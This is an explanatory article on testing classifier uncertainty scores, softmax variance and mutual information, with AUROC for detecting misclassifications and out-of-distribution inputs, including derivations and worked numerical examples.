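# Testing a classifier's uncertainty with AUROC: softmax variance and mutual information as detectors of mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

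## What the test asks and what it needs

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to score how far each prediction can be trusted. With a good score, a diagnostic model could pass difficult cases to a doctor and handle the rest alone. One common test uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The tester ranks inputs by their uncertainty score and checks whether the troublesome ones rank highest. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random troublesome input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Researchers test softmax variance and mutual information this way. Both scores measure how much several predictions for the same input disagree.

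### Why one softmax vector can mislead

A neural network classifier first computes one real number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1, …, z_c into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c))

The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to about 0.87.

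Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave reasons not to read that top probability as the chance that the prediction is right. The exponential grows so fast that small additions to the logits change the probabilities a great deal. The softmax is also a smooth version of a function that puts all the probability on the largest entry, so it rarely gives a flat output, even for an input that belongs to none of the classes. When they fed random noise to a network trained to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. The average was 92% for images of typeface letters and 86% for real digits that the network got wrong.

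Training constrains a network's outputs only near the training data. Elsewhere the logits are extrapolations, and the softmax converts any logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### Sampled predictions

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that a softmax probability is itself a point prediction. In their view, it should come with an uncertainty that describes the spread of possible values. Obtaining a spread requires multiple networks or multiple versions of one network.

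Bayesian statistics has a formal account of where the versions should come from. Instead of a single setting θ of the network's weights, it works with a posterior distribution over all settings, which favours those that explain the training data well and were plausible beforehand. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network of realistic size. Practitioners therefore draw T settings θ_1, …, θ_T from an approximation to it and run the input x through the network once with each. The T softmax vectors that come out are the sampled predictions. Their average,

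p̄(x) = (1/T) · (p(x, θ_1) + … + p(x, θ_T)),

is the mean prediction, and its largest entry gives the predicted class.

The methods differ in how they find the T settings. A deep ensemble trains the same architecture T times from different random starting weights. MC (Monte Carlo) dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network, at prediction time too, so each pass uses a different sub-network. The Laplace approximation draws the weights from a Gaussian centred on their trained values. This Gaussian is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) also draws from a Gaussian, but fits it to the weights that the network passes through during extra training.

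Wilson's group samples from a linearised network. They replace the trained network f, with weights θ̂, by its first-order approximation

f̃(θ, x) = f(θ̂, x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. They then shift the weights at random, train the linear model until it fits the training data again, and repeat this T times. Large networks usually have more weights than the data can pin down, so the runs end at different solutions, which agree on the training inputs and can part company away from them. The group's later paper, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, asks whether it is enough to do this with the weights of the final layer alone.

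Computing time is a large part of the motivation. The 2026 paper describes deep ensembles as the gold standard for performance, but each member needs a full training run. The ensemble took 47 hours and 50 minutes for ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Last-layer sampling took 34 seconds, starting from an already trained network.

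These samples all approximate the true posterior, some of them probably poorly. In their 2025 survey, Wilson and colleagues say that MC dropout is unlikely to converge to the true posterior. They also say that the classical justification for the Laplace approximation assumes that the data grow without limit while the number of weights stays fixed, which describes modern networks badly. An AUROC computed from sampled predictions therefore evaluates the sampling method and the score together, because the same score formula can rank the same images differently when the samples come from another method.

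### Ambiguity and ignorance

Several predictions are preferable to one because a classifier can be unsure in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the labels, and more training data would not remove it. For example, people labelling handwritten marks halfway between a 4 and a 9 will split between the two digits, so every network that has learned the task well should give each digit a probability of about 0.5.

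Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Suppose someone shows the digit classifier a photograph of a shoe. Its training did not determine what it should output for such an image, so half of the sampled predictions might put nearly all the probability on 4 and the other half on 9.

The mean prediction is about 0.5 for each digit in both cases, and only the disagreement distinguishes them. Malinin and Gales (2018) generalize this point in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. They picture each softmax vector as a point on a simplex, which for three classes is a triangle with a fully confident prediction at each corner. Sampled predictions for an ambiguous input cluster tightly around the middle, while those for an unfamiliar input should scatter over the whole triangle. The entropy of the mean prediction, a measure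 of how flat it is, can be high in both cases, so finding the source of the uncertainty requires a measure of spread, for which they name mutual information.

Malinin and Gales distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. They treat uncertainty from a mismatch between training and test data as a separate kind because it calls for a different response, such as collecting training data that resembles the new inputs. They note that the Bayesian framework includes it in model, or epistemic, uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues (2026) follow the Bayesian usage, under which the shoe is a case of epistemic uncertainty.

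The sampled predictions may not scatter on the shoe. The designers of Bayesian methods aim for samples that agree near the training data and diverge far from it, but Malinin and Gales warn that this is hard to guarantee for networks with tens of millions of weights. All T networks may have learned the same pattern and classify the shoe as a 4. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given method avoids this.

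### The two questions

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In practice, the ID inputs are held-out test images from the training dataset, and the OOD inputs are images from another dataset. Wilson and colleagues name two situations in which a classifier's user needs an uncertainty score, and the test has one part for each.

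In the first case, the tester wants to know whether the score flags the classifier's mistakes on familiar kinds of input. The tester sorts a labelled ID test set into correct and incorrect predictions, computes the score for every input, and measures how often an incorrect prediction scores higher than a correct one.

In the second, the input is of an unfamiliar kind, so no answer the classifier can give is right. To check whether the score flags such inputs, the tester compares correctly predicted ID inputs with OOD ones. Wilson and colleagues leave the ID mistakes out of this comparison because a good method should give them high variance too, which would count against the method if they stayed in the familiar group.

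Besides the sampled predictions, the test needs only class labels for one dataset and a second dataset from somewhere else. It does not require the correct level of uncertainty for each image, which nobody knows for real photographs. Instead, it uses two imperfect proxies: whether the classifier is wrong about an image, and whether the image comes from the second dataset. For example, the classifier will get about half of the marks between 4 and 9 wrong, but the sampled predictions may agree perfectly on every one of them. A score that measures disagreement would then fail to flag those errors.

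### Where the test came from

The two tasks have been paired since at least 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed them as standard tasks for the field, with AUROC as one of the measures. They scored each input by a single network's maximum softmax probability, which did well even though they had just shown it to be misleading. For detecting mistakes, its AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, compared with 50% for a random score. For separating CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95%. The score did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data, with an AUROC of 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs.

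These results are consistent with the 91% confidence on noise because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Misclassified and unfamiliar inputs got high probabilities, but correctly classified inputs tended to get even higher ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their figures as a baseline that they hoped others would beat.

In 2018, Malinin and Gales used both tasks to evaluate Prior Networks, which are single networks that output a distribution over softmax vectors. The follow-up paper *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) uses mutual information instead of the maximum probability as the score for OOD detection. It again compares methods by AUROC, and one of them is an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

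In 2025, Wilson and colleagues proposed the variance of the maximum softmax probability across the sampled predictions. They initially evaluated it by plotting its distribution for three groups of test images. For a deep ensemble trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the median variance was 0.000013 on correct predictions, 0.040 on incorrect ones and 0.109 on MNIST digits. Softmax vectors made from random logits gave about 0.020 in every group. The ensemble's medians differ clearly between groups, but three medians per method are awkward to compare across many methods and datasets. The paper reported AUROC only for other scores, including the maximum softmax probability, entropy and the variance of the logits.

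In the 2026 paper, Wilson and colleagues define two AUROC metrics that use softmax variance as the score. VARROC-ID compares correct with incorrect ID predictions, and VARROC-OOD compares correct ID predictions with OOD inputs. The versions that use mutual information are called VARROC-MI-ID and VARROC-MI-OOD. Wilson and colleagues write that the metrics "are not novel" and consist of existing measures of model quality applied to existing measures of uncertainty. They also cite a closely related 2024 metric by Miani and colleagues that used the variance of the logits, and say they prefer softmax probabilities because the prediction is made in that space.

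### Why not calibration error or likelihood

One older measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group. Another, negative log-likelihood, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Wilson and colleagues list both, along with ordinary AUROC, among common classification metrics that, in their view, are flawed, rest on poor measures of uncertainty, or measure predictive ability. They do not say which criticism applies to which metric.

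The 2025 paper argues that metrics such as calibration error and likelihood judge the softmax output, which is the point prediction, and leave out the spread that should come with it. When computed from the mean prediction, they give the same result for a method whose samples all sit at 0.5, as with the ambiguous digit, and a method whose samples split evenly between 0 and 1, as with the shoe. A method can also improve its likelihood simply by classifying more accurately, without getting better at detecting where it fails.

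This is a reason not to rely on these measures alone, and the 2026 paper still uses them in places. It reports calibration error and likelihood for its regression tasks, where the prediction is a number and the variance enters the likelihood directly. For image classification, it adds a modified likelihood, the log pointwise predictive density, to the four AUROC figures. Wilson and colleagues give every method the same mean, the output of the original trained network, and divide each logit by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the method's variance for that logit. A large variance pulls the logits towards zero and flattens the probabilities, which raises the score when the network is wrong and lowers it when the network is right. Because all methods share the same mean, differences in the score come from the variances. Unlike AUROC, the score also depends on the overall scale of the variances, which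 Wilson and colleagues tune on 2,000 held-out images before computing it.

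## How softmax variance and mutual information are computed, and when they disagree

Softmax variance and mutual information both reduce the T sampled predictions for an input to one number. Let p_tk be the probability that sample t gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average of p_1k, …, p_Tk, which is entry k of the mean prediction. The variance of class k across the samples is

v_k = (1/T) · [(p_1k − p̄_k)² + … + (p_Tk − p̄_k)²].

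An input has c of these variances, one for each class, and researchers turn them into a score in several ways.

### Variance scores

In the 2026 paper, Wilson and colleagues use v_k for the predicted class alone, which is the class with the largest entry in the mean prediction. They call this the variance of the maximum softmax prediction, but the name also fits the variance of the T samples' largest entries, whichever classes those entries belong to. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists that second version among its measures of ensemble diversity. The second version can be zero even when the samples favour opposite classes. If one sample is (0.9, 0.1) and the other is (0.1, 0.9), both maxima are 0.9 and their variance is zero, while the variance of either class's probability is 0.16.

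Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, average the variance over all classes:

(1/c) · (v_1 + … + v_c).

With two classes, this equals the variance of the predicted class, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and so have the same variance. With more classes, the two scores can differ. The term "softmax variance" is ambiguous. Wilson and colleagues, for example, describe the quantity in their plots of two toy datasets once as the variance summed over classes and once as the largest variance of any class.

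Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, work with the logits, before the softmax. They place a Gaussian with covariance matrix M around the trained weights and replace the network by its linear approximation, as Wilson and colleagues do. The variances of the logits then add up to

Tr(J(x) · M · J(x)ᵀ),

where J(x) is the same matrix of derivatives as in the linearised network, and Tr, the trace, adds the diagonal entries of a matrix. This formula needs no sampled predictions, so it has no sampling noise. Miani and colleagues consider two choices of M. Both allow the weights to vary most in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. The exact matrix would have a row and a column for every weight in the network, so most of the paper concerns a way to compress it.

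Another reason to prefer softmax probabilities over logits, as Wilson and colleagues do, is that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Samples that differ only by such a shift have logit variance even though their predictions are identical. But the softmax also shrinks some differences between samples almost to nothing. Suppose the gap between a two-class network's logits is 8 in one sample and 12 in another. Both samples give the predicted class a probability above 0.999, and the softmax variance is about 0.00000003. Gaps of −2 and 2 are just as far apart, but their softmax variance is 0.145.

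### Mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly a softmax vector spreads its probability:

H(p) = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_c ln p_c),

with 0 · ln 0 counted as 0. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln c, when all classes have equal probability. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the samples:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) · [H(p_1) + … + H(p_T)].

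Mutual information is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. Switching from nats to bits multiplies every score by the same factor, about 1.44, so the ranking stays the same.

For the ambiguous digit, every sample is (0.5, 0.5), so both terms are 0.693 and MI is zero. For the photograph of a shoe, half of the samples assign all the probability to class 4 and half assign it all to class 9. The mean prediction still has entropy 0.693, but each sample has entropy zero, so MI is 0.693.

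The name comes from a question about the network's weights. As Smith and Gal explain, MI is the amount of information that a person would expect to gain about the weights by learning the input's true label. If all plausible weight settings give the same prediction, the label cannot favour one setting over another. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent form for a finite ensemble:

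MI = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_k p_tk ln(p_tk / p̄_k),

where Σ_t and Σ_k add over the samples and the classes. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one sample from the mean prediction, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is never negative and is zero only when all the samples are identical.

Variance splits in a similar way. In a two-class problem with mean probability m for one class, a label drawn at random from the mean prediction has variance m(1 − m), and

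m(1 − m) = (average of p_t(1 − p_t)) + v.

On the right, the average is taken over the label variance that each sample predicts, and v is the variance across the samples. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) confuses m(1 − m) with v. It recommends MI over variance for two-class problems, arguing that variance is high whenever the mean is near 0.5, even if the samples agree. That is true of m(1 − m) but not of v, which is zero for the ambiguous digit, as MI is.

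### Smith and Gal's derivation

Earlier studies had used softmax variance with some success to detect adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Smith and Gal considered the score rather ad hoc and set out to explain its success by deriving it from MI. They start from MI written class by class:

MI = Σ_k [(1/T) · Σ_t p_tk ln p_tk − p̄_k ln p̄_k].

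Near p = 1, the logarithm of p is approximately p − 1. Putting this in place of both logarithms gives

MI ≈ Σ_k [(1/T) · Σ_t p_tk(p_tk − 1) − p̄_k(p̄_k − 1)].

The average of p_tk over the samples is p̄_k, so the terms without squares cancel. What remains for each class is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance:

MI ≈ v_1 + … + v_c.

This is c times the class-averaged variance, so it would rank inputs identically. Wilson and colleagues cite the derivation when they write that softmax variance and MI are "equal up to leading order". They report that the two scores give similar AUROCs in practice.

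"Leading" here refers to powers of p − 1. Replacing ln p with p − 1 is accurate only when p is close to 1, and at most one entry in a softmax vector can be. At p = 0.01, ln p is −4.6, while p − 1 is −0.99. Even near 1, the approximation is not exact to second order. If p = 1 − d for a small d, p ln p is about −d + d²/2, whereas p(p − 1) is −d + d². Smith and Gal's first term therefore doubles the squared part, which becomes the variance. The derivation relates the two scores but gives no reason to expect them to rank inputs in the same order.

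### Expanding around the mean prediction

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the mean prediction instead. The approximation is then accurate when the samples lie close together, wherever on the simplex they are. For a single class, the function to approximate is f(p) = p ln p, with second derivative 1/p. Close to the mean p̄_k,

f(p_tk) ≈ f(p̄_k) + f′(p̄_k)(p_tk − p̄_k) + (p_tk − p̄_k)² / (2p̄_k).

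Averaging over the samples removes the middle term, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, and turns the squared deviations into the variance. Adding up the classes gives

MI ≈ ½ · (v_1/p̄_1 + … + v_c/p̄_c).

Each variance now has the weight 1/(2p̄_k). This equals 1, the weight in Smith and Gal's sum, only when the class's mean probability is 0.5. For a class with mean probability 0.05, the weight is 10.

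Toure and Stephens compared the weighted sum with exact MI on 7,948 photographs of retinas, which their network sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease using 30 samples per image. The rank correlation was 0.998, where 1 would mean the same order. The weighted sum approximates MI less accurately when the samples are far apart or skewed and the mean probability is small. On CIFAR-100, the weighted sum was on average 1.17 times MI for one Bayesian network and 1.89 times MI for MC dropout.

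### An example in which the order reverses

Two example inputs, each with two classes and two samples, show the effect of the weights. Input A has the samples (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). The mean prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and each probability is 0.1 from its mean, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.0100. The mean prediction has entropy 0.693 nats and each sample has entropy 0.673 nats, so MI is the difference, 0.020 nats.

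Input B has the samples (0.99, 0.01) and (0.85, 0.15), with mean (0.92, 0.08). Each probability differs from its mean by 0.07, so the variance is 0.07² = 0.0049. The mean prediction has entropy 0.279. The samples have entropies of 0.056 and 0.423, which average 0.239, so MI is 0.039 nats.

Variance therefore scores A about twice as high as B, while MI scores B about twice as high as A. The weighted sum, which divides each class's variance by its mean probability, accounts for most of this reversal. It is ½ · (0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5) = 0.020 for A and ½ · (0.0049/0.92 + 0.0049/0.08) = 0.033 for B, nearly all of it from the unlikely class. B's true MI is higher, at 0.039, because a deviation of 0.07 is large relative to a mean of 0.08. Smith and Gal's unweighted sum gives 0.020 for A, which is right because both means are one half, but 0.0098 for B, about a quarter of the true MI.

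Which order is preferable depends on whether the same change in probability should count equally everywhere between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues think it should. They propose that any measure of epistemic uncertainty must stay the same when the whole distribution of samples shifts without changing its spread. MI does not meet this requirement. Their example compares probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with those spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. Variance is the same in both cases, but MI is higher in the second. They report MI values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, although the definition gives 0.039 and 0.043, a much smaller increase.

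Toure and Stephens reply that this sensitivity to location is useful. In input B, the probability of the unlikely class rises from 1% in one sample to 15% in the other. If that class is a dangerous disease, the difference matters more than a move from 40% to 60%, which leaves the patient in doubt either way. The argument is convincing when mistakes about rare classes do serious harm, but less so in error detection, where all that matters is whether the prediction is wrong. If the mean predictions are accurate, the classifier will misclassify half of the inputs like A and only 8% of those like B, so variance is more useful there because it ranks A above B.

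### How the ceilings work

In the two-class case, m(1 − m) is the sum of v and the average of p_t(1 − p_t). That average cannot be negative, so v cannot exceed m(1 − m), and v reaches this limit only if every sample gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The limit is 0.25 at m = 0.5, 0.074 at m = 0.92 and 0.0099 at m = 0.99. With more than two classes, it applies to each class separately. When m is near 0 or 1, the variance must therefore be small however much the samples' logits differ, an effect Toure and Stephens call boundary suppression.

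With two classes, the weighted sum simplifies to v / (2m(1 − m)), which is half the ratio of the variance v to its maximum, m(1 − m). Input A's variance is 4.0% of its maximum and input B's is 6.7%, so MI ranks B first.

Boundary suppression had a large effect when Toure and Stephens scored only the two severe grades of eye disease, the more severe of which had a mean probability of about 0.06. They used each score to choose which patients to refer to a doctor, left the rest to the network, and measured the share of severe cases the network missed, averaged over different referral rates. The plain sum of the two variances gave 0.650, and the same sum with each variance divided by its mean probability gave 0.327, where lower is safer. The difference was small when the scores covered all four grades. The summed variance gave 0.457 and MI gave 0.436, each with a margin of about 0.02. Dividing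 by the mean probability therefore matters most when the score is for particular rare classes.

A confident mean prediction also suppresses exact MI. Smith and Gal point out that MI can never exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, which is small when the mean is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and one sample in a hundred puts all its probability on the first while the other 99 put all theirs on the second. The variance is 0.0099, which is the most it can be with that mean but only 4% of the highest possible variance. MI is 0.056 nats, or 8% of its highest possible value. The weighted sum gives 0.5, nine times the exact MI. In this case, the confident mean barely reduces the weighted sum, and it reduces MI less than it reduces the variance.

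Because entropy is at most ln c, so is MI. It is also at most ln T. If we pick one of the T samples at random and draw a label from it, MI measures how much we learn from the label about which sample we picked. Identifying one of T equally likely samples takes ln T nats, so MI can't exceed that. With ten samples the limit is 2.30 nats, even though the number of classes would allow 4.61 on CIFAR-100 and 6.91 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes. MI reaches ln T only if no two samples give any probability to the same class.

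More than two classes create further ways for the scores to disagree. The table gives three extreme cases with ten samples and ten classes.

| Sampled predictions | Variance of predicted class | Variance averaged over classes | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five put everything on class 1, five on class 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Each puts everything on a different class | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| All give class 1 a probability of 0.6; five put the rest on class 2, five on class 3 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.28 |

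When ten samples each predict a different class, they disagree as much as possible, but the variance of the predicted class's probability is only slightly more than a third of its value for an even split between two classes. This is because the mean probability of each class falls to 0.1, which lowers the maximum possible variance. The effect could matter for OOD detection if the samples scatter over many classes. The predicted class's variance is also zero when the samples agree on that class's probability and disagree only about the other classes. MI and the variance averaged over all classes both increase with that disagreement, and both are higher for the ten-way scatter than for the two-way split. Some differences between a variance score and MI therefore arise because the score uses only one class, and a tester can remove them by averaging over the classes.

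### What ten samples can measure

Wilson and colleagues used 100 samples for SWAG and ten for deep ensembles and MC dropout. They also used ten for their linearised networks in nearly all of the image tests. Wimmer and colleagues note that deep ensembles are usually limited to five to ten members because training them takes so much computation. Scores computed from so few samples are biased, noisy estimates of the values that an unlimited number of samples would give.

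Dividing by the number of samples, T, biases the variance downward because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The estimate is (T − 1)/T of the true variance on average, or 10% too small with ten samples. Toure and Stephens avoid this by dividing by T − 1. The choice cannot change an AUROC if every input has the same number of samples, because it multiplies all the scores by the same constant.

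MI also comes out too low. The average entropy of the samples is right on average, but the entropy of their mean is too low, because the mean varies from one set of ten samples to the next and entropy is a concave function (it curves downwards, so variation lowers its average). When the samples lie close together, MI is again too low by about one part in T, but otherwise the error depends on how the samples are distributed. Suppose each sample has a 5% chance of putting all its probability on class 2 and otherwise puts it all on class 1. The true MI is 0.199 nats, but ten samples give 0.147 on average, which is 26% too low, while the variance is only 10% too low. Since the size of the error in MI differs between inputs, it can change their ranking.

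The noise is a larger problem. In this example, all ten samples put all their probability on class 1 about 60% of the time, and both scores are then zero. When exactly one sample puts it all on another class, the variance is 0.09, nearly twice its true value of 0.0475. Wimmer and colleagues expect small ensembles to miss such low-probability regions systematically, which would particularly harm estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Variance estimates are noisy even without these rare samples. If the sampled probabilities follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimate is √(2/(T − 1)) times the true variance: 47% with ten samples, 26% with 30 and 14% with 100. If one input has twice the true variance of another, ten samples will rank them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. With 100 samples, the chance is below 0.1%.

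This noise tends to push an informative score's AUROC towards 0.5. It also makes the methods harder to compare, because SWAG's scores come from ten times as many samples as the deep ensemble's. A small lead for SWAG could therefore come from the extra samples, whereas a deep ensemble that does better than SWAG does so despite having fewer samples.

Published checks on the number of samples do not establish whether ten is enough for a ranking. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes of MC dropout and found no significant change with 50 or 500, but it does not report a test with ten. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, warns that too few passes give noisy estimates, and it considered the number sufficient once the average uncertainty changed little with further passes. That criterion is too weak for AUROC, because errors in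 individual images' scores largely cancel in the average but can still change the ranking. Wimmer and colleagues found that the general behaviour of their uncertainty measures was fairly robust to ensemble size, but they too studied averages over whole test sets. A more direct check would be to compute the AUROC several times from separate sets of ten samples and see how much it varies. This takes little computation for MC dropout and last-layer sampling but a lot for deep ensembles.

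Variance and MI also depend on what counts as one sample. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes the MI of a particular finite ensemble from the MI of the distribution its members come from, and studies ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member's prediction is then already an average, and averages differ less from one another than single models do. In an experiment with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, forests disagreed steadily less as the number of trees in each one grew. Ten samples that are each an average of several networks would therefore give lower variance and lower MI than ten single networks, even if all the networks came from the same distribution.

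## How AUROC turns scores into one number, and what it leaves out

To act on an uncertainty score, a user has to pick a threshold and flag every input that scores at or above it. The positive cases are the inputs the user wants to flag, either mistakes or OOD inputs, and the negative cases are the correctly predicted ID inputs. Two numbers describe how well a threshold works: the true-positive rate, which is the share of positive cases it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative cases it flags.

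The detector's accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, a detector that flags nothing is still 95% accurate.

### The curve and the area under it

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more positives and negatives, so neither rate can fall. Suppose a classifier makes four correct predictions, with softmax variances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08, and two errors, with variances of 0.05 and 0.10.

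| Lowest score flagged | Errors flagged | True-positive rate | Correct predictions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The curve has height 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

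Counting pairs gives the same number. Two errors and four correct predictions make eight pairs. The error at 0.10 scores higher than all four correct predictions, and the error at 0.05 scores higher than three of them. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 7/8 = 0.875.

The two calculations always give the same result. The curve moves one step to the right each time the threshold passes a correct prediction, and its height at that step is the share of errors that score higher than that prediction. The area is the average of these heights, which is the share of pairs in the right order. When an error and a correct prediction have the same score, the curve moves up and to the right along a diagonal. The diagonal cuts that pair's part of the area in half, so a tie counts as one half.

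Software sorts the inputs by score instead of comparing every pair. Counting up from the lowest of the 6 scores, the errors in the example rank 4th and 6th. These ranks add up to 10, and the lowest possible sum for two inputs is 1 + 2 = 3. The difference, 7, is the number of pairs in the right order. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard test for whether one group tends to have higher values than another, uses the same sum of ranks. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to confirm that their AUROCs on real data differed from chance.

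### One half and below

An AUROC of 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative case. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, though the value on any one test set will be a little higher or lower. A constant score gives exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. If the sampled predictions for each input were identical, softmax variance and mutual information would both be zero for every input, and both AUROCs would be 0.5 even if the classifier were very accurate.

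An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) trained linear functions of a network's internal features to be close to zero on familiar data. They used the overall size of the functions' outputs as a score, so a high value should indicate an unfamiliar input. For a small network trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 0.223, so the familiar image had the higher score in about 78% of pairs. They explain that one weakness of this score is that a feature vector can score high just because it is long, even if it points in a familiar direction.

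Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.223 into 0.777. But on a more accurate network, the same score had an AUROC of 0.792, which the reversal would turn into 0.208. Choosing the better sign for each network requires labelled OOD inputs, which a tester has but a user may not.

### No scale and no threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. For example, the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability is the square root of the variance, so both have the same AUROC. AUROC therefore cannot show whether a variance of 0.05 is too large, too small or about right. Two methods can have the same AUROC even if one's variances are a hundred times larger than the other's.

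This holds only for transformations of the finished score. Changing the spread of the logits can change the ranking, because the softmax compresses some differences more than others. In an example with two classes and two samples per input, the gaps between the two logits are −1 and 1 for input C, and 0 and 8 for input D. The softmax variance is 0.053 for C and 0.062 for D, so D ranks first. Halving each sample's distance from its input's average gap changes the gaps to −0.5 and 0.5 for C, and 2 and 6 for D. The variances fall to 0.015 for C and 0.003 for D, so C ranks first.

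Wilson and colleagues' sampling method randomly shifts the weights before retraining the linear model. Increasing the size of this shift spreads the sampled logits further apart, which can change the AUROC of softmax variance, even though multiplying all the variances by the same positive number cannot.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds and doesn't identify which one to use. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the false-alarm probability, the chance that the detector flags an ID input. They note that earlier studies set this probability to the same level for every method, then compare the share of OOD inputs each method catches.

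A set of held-out ID inputs, the calibration set, is enough to find a threshold for the chosen level. For a new input, the tester counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high and computes

p = (1 + that count) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

With 999 calibration images and a level of 5%, the detector flags a new image if at most 49 of them score at least as high. The false-alarm probability is then at most 5% on average over all possible calibration sets. For a particular set, it is usually between 3.6% and 6.4%. Magesh and colleagues consider the average guarantee too weak for this reason. Their procedure adjusts the thresholds so that the guarantee applies to the calibration set in use. They add that no such guarantee is possible for the share of OOD inputs caught without some knowledge of the OOD inputs that will arrive.

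### Rare errors and false alarms

The true-positive rate is calculated only from the positive cases and the false-positive rate only from the negative ones, so AUROC does not depend on how common positive cases are. But the number of inputs a user has to check, and the share of them that are errors, both depend on how common errors are. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a threshold has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. It flags 40 of the 50 errors and 190 of the 950 correct predictions, so 17% of the 230 flagged inputs are errors. If the classifier got 500 inputs wrong and the two rates stayed the same, the threshold would flag 400 errors and 100 correct predictions, and 80% of the flagged inputs would be errors.

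A score with only two values, high for the flagged inputs and low for the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.80 in both cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel place 80% on the border between "fair" and "good", on a scale they call debatable and imprecise. Whether the detector is good enough for someone who has to check 230 predictions to find 40 errors depends on how much harm a missed error does.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision against the true-positive rate, or recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each positive case, and average these values. In the example with six inputs, the precision is 1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPR is 0.83. If there were ten copies of each correct prediction, the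 precision at the second error would drop to 2/12 and the AUPR to 0.58, while the AUROC would still be 0.875.

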